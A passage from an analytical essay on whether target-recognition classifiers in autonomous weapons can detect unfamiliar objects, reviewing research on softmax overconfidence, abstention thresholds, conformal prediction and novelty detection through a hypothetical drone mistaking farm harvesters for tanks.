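The length recogniser gave its highest confidence scores to the objects least like its training examples. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of neural networks behaves the same way.

A ReLU passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a straight-line function of the input. The proof then takes three steps.

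1. Pick an input and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. Since there are only finitely many regions and none of them has dents, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
2. In that last region, the raw score of each class is a fixed slope times α, plus a constant.
3. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of every other class by a margin that grows in proportion to α. Its softmax share therefore tends to 1.

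For example, if the constants are zero, moving the beet harvester's image twice as far out doubles the raw scores from 6, 2 and 1 to 12, 4 and 2, as the doubled row in the table shows. Moving it three times as far out raises the share for "tank" to about 0.99999.

The proof assumes that the network consists of piecewise linear operations, which covers the convolutional networks common in image recognition at the time but not standard transformers. It also assumes that no two classes have the same slopes in the outer region. Hein and colleagues thought it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break this condition, and when it holds, exceptions within a region are vanishingly rare. The most important assumption for a weapon is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values cannot, because a camera can only record brightness up to a maximum, and Hein and colleagues say that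 the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images.

The experimenters tested how much protection the limit on pixel brightness gives. They made images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Many of the resulting inputs were no longer valid images, so they also forced the scaled noise back into the permitted range of brightness. Ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of these images. The limit evidently did little to protect these networks, at least against inputs built to exploit the weakness.

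Softmax alone does not produce this effect. In an older design, the radial basis function network, each raw score depends on how close the input is to stored training examples. When the input is far from all of them, every raw score approaches zero and the shares become nearly equal. Hein and colleagues proved this too, to show that a classifier can be unsure far from its training data.

### What ordinary strange images do

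The paper's results on unaltered images are less dramatic. The network trained on handwritten digits gave the digit it rated most likely an average probability of 0.99 on new digits, 0.82 on handwritten letters, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.46 on plain noise. Its confidence fell as the images became less like digits, whereas in the theorem confidence rises when inputs move very far from the training data.

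In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks on eight datasets of images and text. They measured how easily a simple program could tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The easier this was, the closer the networks' outputs tended to come to one constant answer, the best that could be given without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is the proportion of each class in the training data.

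They argue that this happens because strange inputs match the network's learned weights poorly. The signal shrinks as it passes through the layers, so the output depends mostly on constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that deep networks can easily lose the signal this way.

If half the drone's training images showed tanks, 30% armoured carriers and 20% rocket launchers, the classifier would tend to give something very strange shares of about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the drone would not fire. But if 90% of the images showed tanks, the share for "tank" would tend towards 0.9 and set off a strike. Whether the drone holds its fire therefore depends on how many images of each weapon the engineers happened to collect.

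This does not contradict the theorem, because Hein and colleagues followed inputs outwards without limit, while Kang and colleagues mostly used photographs, sketches and blurred or noisy pictures. Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Images they had altered to fool a digit classifier pushed its answers away from the constant. So did speckled noise on photographs of faces when the network was estimating age, perhaps because it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. Kang and colleagues cannot yet predict when answers will drift towards the constant.

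An appendix to *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) still repeats a more sweeping warning from 2019, that a classifier will misclassify an unknown input with high confidence if the input is far from any known data. After Kang's results, it is safer to claim only that an input can be new even when the classifier gives one answer a high share.

For the drone, the most worrying figure is the 0.82 for handwritten letters. An armoured harvester resembles a tank much as the letter O resembles a zero. Unlike noise, it is not far from the training data, so the theorem about distant inputs probably does not explain the strike on it. The classifier had learned to separate tanks from two other kinds of vehicle, and the harvester had enough of the features it relied on to be classified as a tank.

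### Three meanings of "structurally cannot"

Someone who says that a classifier with a fixed list structurally cannot tell that something is new might mean any of three things:

- its output list has no place for "none of these";
- its training gives it no reason to learn what sets unseen things apart;
- no possible addition could help.

A plain classifier has no "none of these" answer. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) calls this the closed-world assumption of softmax and traces it to the requirement that the shares it gives the classes add up to one. The classifier has to assign every input, however odd, to one of its classes. This would be true even if the network's inner layers responded to harvesters and tanks in completely different ways, because the program would have no answer that could express the difference.

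Engineers usually train a classifier by reducing a penalty, the negative logarithm of the share it gives to the right class. For a training image of a tank with a share of 0.976, the penalty is about 0.025. If the raw scores double, it falls to about 0.0004. Training can therefore reward higher confidence on images that the classifier already gets right. Every term in the penalty comes from an image of a listed class, so two networks with identical outputs on the training images have the same penalty, even if their outputs differ for every harvester in the country.

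Rabinowitz and colleagues describe how a classifier loses useful information. In its last layer, a network multiplies the score for each detected feature by a weight and adds the results to get a raw score for a class. Suppose the armoured harvester scores 3 for "angular metal", 2 for "long tube" and 5 for "rotating reel", and the weights for "tank" are 1, 1.5 and 0. The raw score is 3 + 3 + 0 = 6. The reel is the best evidence that this is not a tank, but it has no effect on the score. Its zero weight does no harm in telling the listed classes apart, since none of them has a reel.

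The same pattern appeared in a real network. For one class out of a thousand, the average raw score was 8.96 on 40 images that belonged to the class and 8.14 on the images of unknown things that the network most confidently assigned to it. The raw score alone hardly separates these groups. The network may also lose information about novelty before the last layer. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors relying only on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies whose novel features the network never learned to encode. In that case, the last layer might not receive a feature like the "rotating reel" at all.

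Still, a network can learn to separate familiar inputs from new ones without being trained to do so. The largest share from the digit network separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.97, and digits from letters with an AUROC of 0.88. The claim about training correctly describes what the penalty rewards, but it does not establish that the finished network carries no information about novelty.

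Despite both points, adding something to the classifier could still help, because a system does not necessarily share the limits of its components. An anchored sea mine, for example, cannot detect that it has broken loose until somebody fits a switch to its cable.

Researchers have built several kinds of additions. Rabinowitz and colleagues left the trained network unchanged and compared all its features, including those with weights near zero, with the class average. Combining this comparison with the raw score gave averages of 0.65 for images that belonged and 0.37 for unknown ones, a much clearer separation than before.

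Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, added estimates of how likely an input is to come from the training source or from elsewhere, and blended the usual shares with an even split accordingly. If the beet harvester is equally likely to have come from either, its share for "tank" falls from 0.976 to

0.5 × 0.976 + 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.65,

and the drone holds fire. They proved that far from the training data the shares come as close to equal as one likes, even when the classifier underneath is one of the networks covered by the earlier theorem. This does what Hein and colleagues had asked for when they concluded that only a change of architecture could solve the problem.

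The Bayesian approach, which averages over many plausible settings of a network's weights, also helps. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) showed that doing this in the last layer alone keeps confidence from climbing all the way to 1 far from the data. But *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) pointed out that confidence can still settle at a high level, because the average raw score and its uncertainty grow at the same rate. The extension makes the uncertainty grow faster, so that far from the data, confidence is provably spread evenly over the possible answers.

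Changing the training target can be enough to make a network decline strange inputs. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each answer, with 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. With ten classes, the average reward for naming one blindly is −3.5. When strange inputs push the network's predictions towards the average rewards, it therefore declines, whereas a standard classifier never declined on the same images.

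The guarantees concern inputs far from the training data, and a harvester is unlikely to be one. To reduce overconfidence, Hein and colleagues trained the digit network to spread its confidence equally across the ten classes when shown noise, including noise they had adjusted to provoke high confidence. On noise, its average confidence fell from 0.46 to 0.10, the lowest possible with ten classes, and on clothing it fell from 0.65 to 0.24. On letters, which look more like digits, it fell only from 0.82 to 0.75.

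Critics could reply that every addition is built from a limited set of examples and assumptions, so some object will always get past it. That is very likely true, but the competence condition requires only adequate second-order competence. Testing is needed to determine whether a particular addition catches enough of what could easily turn up on a particular stretch of farmland, since this cannot be deduced from the arithmetic of softmax.

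The distinction between the meanings also raises a problem for premise 4, that autonomous weapons rely on closed-world classifiers. If the term covers only plain classifiers, premise 3 holds, at least for unlisted objects, but premise 4 is false of any weapon whose makers have added something that can override the list. If the term covers every system that contains a trained classifier, premise 4 applies to more weapons, but premise 3 then depends on the claim that no addition could help, which nobody has proved. Safaei and colleagues developed an early example of such an addition for target recognition. They designed their module for unknown classes to work with any existing recogniser, and it outperformed many other open-set methods in their tests.

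## Abstention: letting the machine decline to decide

Abstention means declining to give any of the available answers. It is the simplest addition to a classifier and the first technical reply to premise 3. A drone that abstains whenever its confidence is too low seems to hold back where its first-order competence ends, as the thin reading requires. The farmland drone already does this crudely, since it doesn't strike if the largest share is below 0.8. But its designers need a reason for choosing 0.8 over any other figure.

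### A threshold derived from costs

In 1970, C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, showed how to set the threshold according to how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a wrongful strike carries a penalty of 100, in arbitrary units, and holding fire against a real target carries a penalty of 5. Correct strikes and sparing a harvester carry no penalty. Let p be the probability that the target is real.

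1. A strike is wrongful with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 100(1 − p).
2. Holding fire costs something only if the target is real, so its expected cost is 5p.
3. Striking is cheaper if 100(1 − p) < 5p, which is the same as 100 < 105p.
4. The drone should therefore strike only if p > 100/105, or about 0.952.

This is the earlier inequality for expected good and harm, with the good a strike would do counted as the loss from forgoing it. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, sets out Chow's own version, which assigns the same penalty to every refusal. The threshold is then 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. A fixed penalty suits a sorting office, where a clerk has to read every envelope the machine refuses, but it doesn't suit a drone, because nothing is lost when the drone spares a harvester.

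Chow proved that no other rule refuses fewer cases at the same error rate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, with a refusal cost of 0.2, the rule only requires knowing whether p is above 0.8, so the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. A recogniser's probability estimates can therefore be quite inaccurate as long as they fall on the right side of the threshold.

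The table applies the new threshold to three objects the drone has already met.

| Object | Share for "tank" | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured harvester | 0.87 | strike | hold |
| Tank carrying wounded villagers | 0.97 | strike | strike |
| Beet harvester | 0.976 | strike | strike |

The stricter threshold prevents a strike on the armoured harvester, but it doesn't protect the villagers, because the label "tank" is correct in their case. The beet harvester also passes the threshold, because softmax compares it only with the three listed weapons. At the probability of 0.098 worked out earlier for farmland, the expected loss is about 90 for a strike and about 0.5 for holding fire, so Chow's rule would spare the beet harvester if the rule were given the right probability.

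Chow assumed that the machine knows all the classes and their true probabilities. On that assumption, Dalitz explains, the only reason to refuse is that the leading answers are too close together. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues consider Chow's rule inappropriate when confidence scores are estimated from data, as they are in any real recogniser.

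The designers could raise the threshold further. To stop a strike at 0.976, they would have to set the penalty for a wrongful strike at about 200 instead of 100. If the network's raw scores for the same machine were twice as high, its share would be 0.9996 and the penalty would have to exceed 13,000. A drone with a threshold that high would also let many real tanks go.

### Trading answers for accuracy

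*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes a selective classifier, meaning one that can abstain, as a pair of functions. One assigns a class to the input and the other gives a confidence score, and the classifier answers only if the score reaches a threshold. Its coverage is the proportion of inputs it answers, and its selective accuracy is the proportion of those answers that are right.

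Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and how much it improves accuracy depends on how well the confidence scores rank the cases. A classifier that would get 83 of 100 vehicles right can answer at most 83 of them without a mistake. If it has to answer 90, at least 7 answers will be wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 83/90, or about 92%. At the other extreme, the observer who reports 83% confidence every time gains no accuracy by answering fewer questions.

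Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap between real classifiers and the best case to five sources: inherently ambiguous inputs, a model too simple for the task, poor ranking, too little test data, and a remainder from imperfect training and changed conditions. In tests on photographs of 100 kinds of object, rescaling the confidence scores improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged, because it hardly altered which cases the classifier refused first. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most.

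Abstention worked best on inputs like the classifiers' training data, where a weapon needs it least. When the experimenters corrupted photographs more and more severely, or tested a cancer detector on images from a different hospital system, abstaining no longer separated easy cases from hard ones, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong".

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Engineers who want a mathematical guarantee to go with the threshold can use conformal prediction, which works with any trained classifier. It returns a set of labels instead of a single label, and guarantees that the set contains the correct label with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%.

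Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*. Suppose the engineers set aside 99 labelled images not used for training. They give each image an oddness score, for instance 1 minus the share that the classifier gave to the correct class. When the beet harvester appears, the program tries each label in turn. With the label "tank", the harvester's oddness is 1 − 0.976 = 0.024. If 70 of the 99 images are at least that odd, the label's score is (1 + 70)/(1 + 99) = 0.71. This is above 0.1, so "tank" goes into the set. With the label "armoured carrier", the oddness is 0.982. If only one image is at least that odd, the label's score is 0.02 and it stays out. "Rocket launcher" scores no higher, so the set contains only "tank".

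*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual way to read such sets. Several labels indicate uncertainty, a single label indicates confidence, and an empty set indicates an input too unusual for any class. By that reading, the program's output for the beet harvester counts as confident. Even an empty set would be hard to interpret here, because if a blurred image of a tank splits the softmax total between two classes, an oddness score based on those shares can also exclude every label.

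The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the new image and the 99 others were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption fails if the test images come from a proving ground and the new one from a farm. Even when it holds, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons.

One limitation of a guarantee that the program's label sets contain the right label 90% of the time is that it covers all inputs together, while a weapon fires only at some of them. Suppose the program returns several labels for 60 of 100 objects, and the right label is always among them. For the other 40 it returns a single label, and 10 of those are wrong. The guarantee is met, but a drone that strikes only when the program returns a single label would be wrong in a quarter of its strikes.

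The figure is also an average over possible sets of calibration images, and the engineers have only one. In tests on two datasets, *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that the standard method came within 0.002 of its target on average, but 43% to 51% of individual runs fell below it. Stronger versions of the guarantee hold with high confidence for the calibration data at hand.

Unlisted objects are a bigger problem, because a program that can return only labels it has seen can never label them correctly. Xie and colleagues prove that such a program's coverage (how often its set of labels contains the right one) cannot exceed the probability that the next object has a familiar label. In their example, half of all new objects belong to unseen classes, so a nominal coverage of 90% becomes 50% at most. They add a "joker", a symbol that stands for any unseen label. To decide when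 to include it, they build on the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets will belong to a new species. That estimate depends on how many species the naturalist has seen exactly once.

The joker is an improvement where engineers can sample the environment in which the system will operate. The drone's designers collected thousands of images of three weapons and nothing else. No class appeared exactly once in that collection, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of meeting something new would be zero. To get a useful estimate, they would first have to photograph whatever moves across the farmland, including things that rarely appear.

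### Guarantees about the strikes themselves

A weapon's designers would rather limit the error rate among the cases the machine does answer, and some methods let them state, say with 90% confidence, that at most one accepted answer in twenty is wrong. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested such methods on simulated data, recordings of faulty machines and AI-generated pictures. They also tested the common shortcut of picking a threshold that happened to meet the limit on the calibration data. With a limit of 5%, the shortcut led to error rates above the limit in 49% to 73% of simulated trials.

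The proper methods did well when the test cases came from the same mixture as the calibration data. In one simulation with six groups of cases, the best two methods violated their limits in at most 1% of trials. When the experimenters calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the rate rose to between 9% and 30%. They then used the strictest threshold that any calibration group required. For one method, this cut violations from 27% to 1%, but it also cut the share of cases answered from 62% to 2%.

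The failures came from particular groups. With the AI-generated pictures, one method exceeded a 20% limit in every run whose test set included pictures from all three of the hardest generators, and in no run whose test set included pictures from one or none of them. A farm with armoured harvesters could be such a group for the drone, and the drone's designers would not find this out from data about tanks.

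Strict limits also require a lot of testing. By Zhou and Wang's formula, engineers testing one preset threshold need about 2,300 correct answers in a row to be 90% confident that at most one in a thousand accepted answers is wrong.

A system that knows conditions have changed can recalibrate, but it then answers less often. In tests reported in *Available Guardrails* (2026), when 30% of requests lay outside what the system was built to handle, only 75.3% of the answers that the old threshold let through were correct. Recalibrating for the exact new mixture raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered fewer than half of all requests. When the correct answers to the same inputs changed instead, the recalibrated system abstained on everything at a severity of 10%.

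Abstention is still useful. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that if conditions may change in any way, a guarantee requires either assumptions about the structure of the problem or a system that can abstain in some cases. Some methods go further and reject a whole new setting if it looks too different from the training data, much as a commander might cancel a patrol because the fields no longer resemble the place where the drone passed its tests.

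### Whether an abstaining program suspends judgement

A critic who holds the thick reading will ask whether a program that abstains does anything like what a doubtful person does. Daniela Schuster draws two distinctions to address this question in *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024).

Schuster separates two reasons for abstaining. In ambiguity abstention, more than one answer fits the input well, as when a classifier gives a distant vehicle 0.48 for "tank" and 0.45 for "armoured carrier". In outlier abstention, the input is too unlike the training data, as when a classifier of dog breeds receives a picture of a cat. She compares ambiguity to a lack of sufficient reason for any answer, but treats being an outlier as a positive reason to abstain. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity, while finding outliers usually takes a separate detector.

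She also distinguishes two ways engineers can build abstention in. Attached abstention adds a check to a finished classifier, either before or after it runs. Merged abstention makes "no answer" one of the outputs the program learns to give. Engineers can teach it this by labelling some training images "abstain", or by changing the training penalties to, say, 1 for a wrong answer, 0.2 for abstaining and 0 for a right answer.

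Schuster argues that merged abstention is closer to suspended judgement. Someone who suspends judgement responds to the question they are considering without choosing any of its answers. Suppose a dog classifier with an attached check identifies the breed in a picture as "husky", but the check withholds this answer because the classifier's certainty is too low. In Schuster's view, the program has answered the question about the breed, and its abstention answers a different question, about certainty. When a merged program abstains, it is responding to the question about the breed. She compares a merged program that learned to abstain through the penalty, without examples labelled "abstain", to a person who thinks the question has an answer but cannot find it on the present evidence.

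This argument relies heavily on the order of the steps. Henderson and Horgan's biologist plainly suspended judgement when she held back from calling a bird a pine grosbeak, even though the answer came to her before she checked it. Schuster could reply that she never accepted that answer. But an attached classifier need not count as having accepted "husky" either, since the largest share is only a number until something acts on it.

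Chow's rule raises a further difficulty. Schuster notes that, under this rule, a program penalised α for abstaining should abstain whenever its most likely answer has a probability below 1 − α. An attached threshold of 1 − α produces the same abstentions if it uses the same probabilities. Two drones could therefore hold fire at the same objects every time, although only one would come close to suspending judgement by Schuster's criteria. The farmers below would be equally safe under either drone, and the thin reading treats the two drones alike.

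On the thick reading, merged programs have one advantage over attached checks. They can sometimes indicate what made them abstain, whereas an attached check can report only that the certainty was too low. Schuster describes an experiment by Thulasidasan and colleagues, who gave random labels to 10% of their training images and put a smudge on each of those images. The program learned to abstain on smudged images, and a heat map showed that the smudge was the decisive part. But the program learned this because smudged images repeatedly led to penalties during training. No training image of a tank has a harvester's reel, so nothing would teach the drone to abstain when it detects one.

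Labelling pictures of harvesters "abstain" would help with harvesters but would not cover everything else because, as Dalitz points out, nobody can estimate from training data what the class "unknown" looks like. The best evidence for merging is the network that Kang and colleagues trained with a reward for declining, but the strange images it declined were easier to tell from the training data than an armoured harvester is from a tank.

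### Restraint and hesitation

Roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in IEEE Spectrum that machines could be better than soldiers at holding fire. A robot unsure of a target does not have to protect itself, so it need not shoot first and can prioritize doing no harm. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood reports that supporters of these weapons also argue that robots could use this freedom to gather more information before using force.

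Chow's arithmetic supports Arkin up to a point. If a soldier who holds fire against a real enemy may die as a result, the cost of holding fire might be 50 instead of 5, and the threshold falls from 0.952 to 100/150, or about 0.67. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were in that position. An expendable robot can wait, but this advantage shrinks when it is protecting other people, as armies will often want it to do, because holding fire then puts their lives at risk.

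Arkin's claim also applies only to cases of "low certainty of target identification". The drone's recogniser gave the beet harvester a score of 0.976, which is not low certainty. Even a robot that has no need to protect itself will fire at once if it doesn't detect its own uncertainty.

Almeida, Mendonça and Filgueiras (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the 'Right for Machine Hesitation'*, consider hesitation a uniquely human capacity. They grant that machines can perform multiple verification checks, but they think machines cannot pause for ethical reflection.

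A drone can hesitate, in the sense of stopping to look again before acting, if it has a threshold and a timer. But Almeida and colleagues are right that this drone cannot hesitate in the sense of wondering whether it ought to fire. The tank with the wounded on its deck has a share of 0.97, so the drone would pause only if the threshold were higher than that, and then because of the label, not the wounded. The essay asserts that no machine could ever reflect, but gives little argument for it. The assertion is safe for a program that outputs three shares, but more open to dispute for models that can describe a scene and reason about it in words.

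Arkin's claim and the hesitation claim are compatible, because a machine may be free to wait but have nothing that would make it wait. Almeida and colleagues add that people who work with such weapons may also lose the habit of hesitating. The Patriot crew's training is an example from well before today's machine learning.

### After the machine declines

A drone that declines to strike must then stay and look again, return to base, or refer the case to a person.

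Looking again helps when an object is ambiguous. A vehicle that could be a tank or an armoured carrier at three kilometres may be easy to identify at one kilometre. With an unlisted object, a better view may increase the risk of error, because a sharper picture of angular steel plates can raise the share for "tank". Repeated looks also add risk. If each look at a harvester had a 2% chance of producing a share above the threshold, and the looks were independent, the chance of at least one such result in 60 looks would be 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. The true figure would probably be lower because successive images resemble one another, but a drone that keeps looking until it gets a "yes" still loses most of the protection abstention provides. One remedy is to require a person's approval before the drone strikes an object it has previously declined to strike.

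Going home is safest for the farmers, if the drone can do it. Some attack drones deliver explosives by crashing into the target, and these need somewhere harmless to come down.

Hendrickx and colleagues mention handing doubtful cases to a human expert, which saves time if the machine can deal with the rest. Schuster observes that cases that are hard for the program are often easy for a person, and vice versa. That is encouraging in the case of the harvester, but the person needs a working link, a picture good enough to judge by, and time. Suppose ten drones each find 40 objects an hour and decline 15% of them. One operator then receives 60 cases an hour and has a minute for each, about as long as the Patriot crew had. If the drones used a threshold as cautious as Zhou and Wang's strictest and declined 98%, the operator would have about nine seconds per case.

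According to *Certify or Refuse* (2026), a policy that sends every case to a human guarantees that the machine gives no automatic answer, but this is "not a success". Such a policy might still be a good one for a weapon, but the weapon would no longer be autonomous in the sense that concerns the critics.

### When holding fire costs lives

Suppose a column of tanks is half an hour from a town, and only the drone can stop it. Holding fire against a real tank is now worse, so Chow's rule lowers the threshold for striking. If the loss from holding fire is 100, the same as for a wrongful strike, the threshold falls to 0.5. If the loss is 300, the threshold is 0.25, and under the rule the drone should strike even when three out of four such targets are harvesters.

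Many people will think something has gone wrong by then. Haque's minimum standard forbids the strike, because a 25% chance is far short of a clear preponderance of evidence. Anyone who accepts such a minimum must also accept that the town may sometimes fall because of it, and the competence condition has the same consequence. Its defenders can fairly say that the commander should have had other means of protecting the town, but sometimes there are none.

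Lowering the threshold is a particularly bad response when the object may be unlisted, because the commander would not know what odds she was accepting. If she accepted a 25% chance of being right in order to save a town, she would at least know the odds, but for the beet harvester the recogniser gives 0.976 when the true figure may be 0.098.

Outside emergencies, the pressure to lower the threshold builds more gradually. A commander will hear about a missed tank if it shells her troops the next day, but nobody will report a harvester that the drone correctly spared. If she learns mainly from the missed tanks, she will tend to conclude that the drone abstains too often, even if it is working as its designers intended. If it abstains on half of all targets, or 98% of them, she will probably lower the threshold or use another weapon.

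Either choice can leave the farmers worse off. Dalitz remarks that the weights given to errors in setting a threshold are hard to quantify in practice and therefore somewhat arbitrary, which makes them easy to revise. At a threshold of 0.952, one wrongful strike counts as much as 20 missed tanks, and at 0.8 it counts as much as four. Moving from one to the other is a decision about how much danger to impose on civilians, though it may look like a technical adjustment, and an army could require someone senior to approve it. It would be harder to stop the commander from leaving the threshold alone and shelling the field with artillery, which cannot abstain.

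## Novelty flags: detecting what was not in the training data

Because a classifier can be confident about things it has never seen, engineers have built novelty flags, which signal that an input differs from a system's training data. They call an input out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the training data or is of a different kind. A flag can go off even when the classifier gives one answer a very high share, so a good enough flag would defeat premise 3, at least for unlisted objects.

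### How a flag works

Most methods score how unusual an input is and flag it if the score crosses a threshold. Engineers typically set the threshold so that, say, 95% of held-out images from the listed classes pass unflagged. Methods differ mainly in how they compute the score.

A novelty flag can come from the classifier itself, with an input counted as new if the largest share assigned to any class is low. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes this as a common technique and says it assumes that unknown inputs will get low probabilities. The beet harvester violates that assumption, since it received a share of 0.976 for "tank". Still, the method takes very little to add, and even Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), who criticize it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, rate it as highly competitive with more elaborate methods.

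Other flags measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's internal features. In the earlier example, the armoured harvester scored 3, 2 and 5 for "angular metal", "long tube" and "rotating reel". Suppose the average tank scores 3, 2 and 0. The harvester gets the same raw score for "tank" but lies 5 units from that average. If 95% of tanks lie within 2 units of it, the flag goes off. A common refinement, the Mahalanobis distance, gives less weight to deviations in directions where the known images vary a lot. Another refinement measures the distance to the nearest training examples instead of to an average.

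Engineers can also collect pictures of other things, such as tractors and barns, and train the recogniser to put them in an extra class called "unknown". The module that Safaei and colleagues designed for target recognisers is similar, but it is a yes-or-no classifier that takes the proposed category into account. Warner and Patel (2024) applied such classifiers to satellite pictures of ships in *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, and the classifiers identified unknown images better than OpenMax, the layer that Bendale and Boult used in place of softmax.

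Finally, a program can model the images themselves, without any classes, and flag those to which the model assigns a low probability. *GEPC* (2026) does something similar with a diffusion model, a program that generates images by removing noise step by step. In its radar test, patches of open sea counted as familiar and patches containing a ship as new. The sea is a convenient background because any solid object on it is worth checking, whereas farmland contains many solid objects that are not targets.

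### Results on radar images of vehicles and ships

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) shows what happens without a flag. The study used radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken from several heights. Shaya trained a network on 30 types seen from angles of 15 and 60 degrees and on the other ten seen only from 15 degrees. At 60 degrees, the network recognised 9% of the images of those ten types and labelled 89.5% of them as one of the 30. When no type had training images at 60 degrees, the network got 22.4% right. Including 60-degree images of most types had made the remaining gaps more dangerous, apparently because the network had learned that an image that looked like a 60-degree view must show one of the vehicles it had seen from that angle.

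Shaya calls these errors confident but reports no confidence scores, so a flag on low top scores might have caught some of them. The proposed remedy needs no image. The radar's angle is known, so the system can refer a case to an analyst whenever the library lacks a nearby view of a candidate vehicle. This check is sensible and takes little computation, but it covers only gaps that someone can find in the library's index. It cannot flag a missing view of the armoured harvester, which has no entry in the library.

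Shaya also found that a network could name the right vehicle type 63.3% of the time with the vehicle blanked out of every image, compared with 2.5% for guessing. It had learned to recognise the ground each vehicle stood on. A novelty flag that uses distances computed from such internal features could therefore miss a new vehicle in a familiar field, or flag a familiar tank in a new one.

In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) tested novelty flags on two collections of satellite radar images of cargo ships, fishing vessels and tankers. They removed one ship type at a time from the training data and measured how well each score separated that type from the other two. The table gives the highest AUROC among their six pretrained networks.

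| Collection | Type left out | Low top score | Distance to nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip | Cargo | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| FUSARShip | Fishing | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| FUSARShip | Tanker | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| OpenSARShip | Cargo | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| OpenSARShip | Fishing | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| OpenSARShip | Tanker | 0.58 | 0.48 |

A value below 0.5 means that even the best network tended to rate the unknown ships as less unusual than the known ones. Distance did better in four of the six cases, but its score for tankers was 0.88 in one collection and only 0.48 in the other. The figures are also slightly optimistic, since nobody can pick the best of six networks without examples of the ship that is supposed to be unknown. With cargo ships left out of FUSARShip, the best network had excellent first-order competence, sorting the remaining two types with 97% accuracy, but its second-order competence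 was poor, as no flag scored above 0.63 at detecting the cargo ships.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues found the opposite fault in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025). The team, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types from a standard military collection, with heavy artificial noise added. Their flag measured each image's distance to the nearest training example, with a threshold that only about 1% of familiar images should exceed. The table gives the range over four networks.

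| Test images | Flagged as new | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a much steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | no right answer |
| Random noise | 100% | no right answer |

The flag caught everything that was plainly not a radar image of a vehicle. It also flagged roughly half to nine tenths of the clean simulated images, nearly all of which the networks classified correctly. It was of some use on the real images from similar angles, where the networks got 52% to 78% of the flagged images right and 76% to 92% of the others. But Rainey and colleagues conclude that it is a poor proxy for whether a network can do its task. A novelty flag measures difference from the training data, whereas second-order competence requires judging whether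 that difference puts the case beyond what the system can do.

Older tests on that military collection, known as MSTAR, usually train a recogniser on seven of its ten vehicle types and hold back three. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses this design and finds that methods that sort known vehicles well also tend to reject unknown ones well. Awais and colleagues' results for cargo ships are a reason not to rely on that pattern. The design also addresses a different worry from the farmer's. The three types held back are a tank and two armoured troop carriers, so a recogniser that mistakes one of them for a listed vehicle has usually still found a military target.

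### Unusual features and new objects

Li and colleagues argue that we should expect such failures. A low top score shows that the classifier is unsure which listed class to choose, and a large distance shows that an input has unusual features. Neither is the same as coming from outside the training classes. An ambiguous picture of a known object can have a low top score, and a new object can have ordinary features.

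In one demonstration, researchers trained an image network to 95% accuracy on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so cats and dogs had nearly the same features.

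The farmland drone is in the same position, with three classes and a lookalike. In the worked example, the distance flag caught the armoured harvester only because the network had a feature for the reel. Without that feature, the harvester would have scored 3 and 2, the same as the average tank, so its distance would have been zero.

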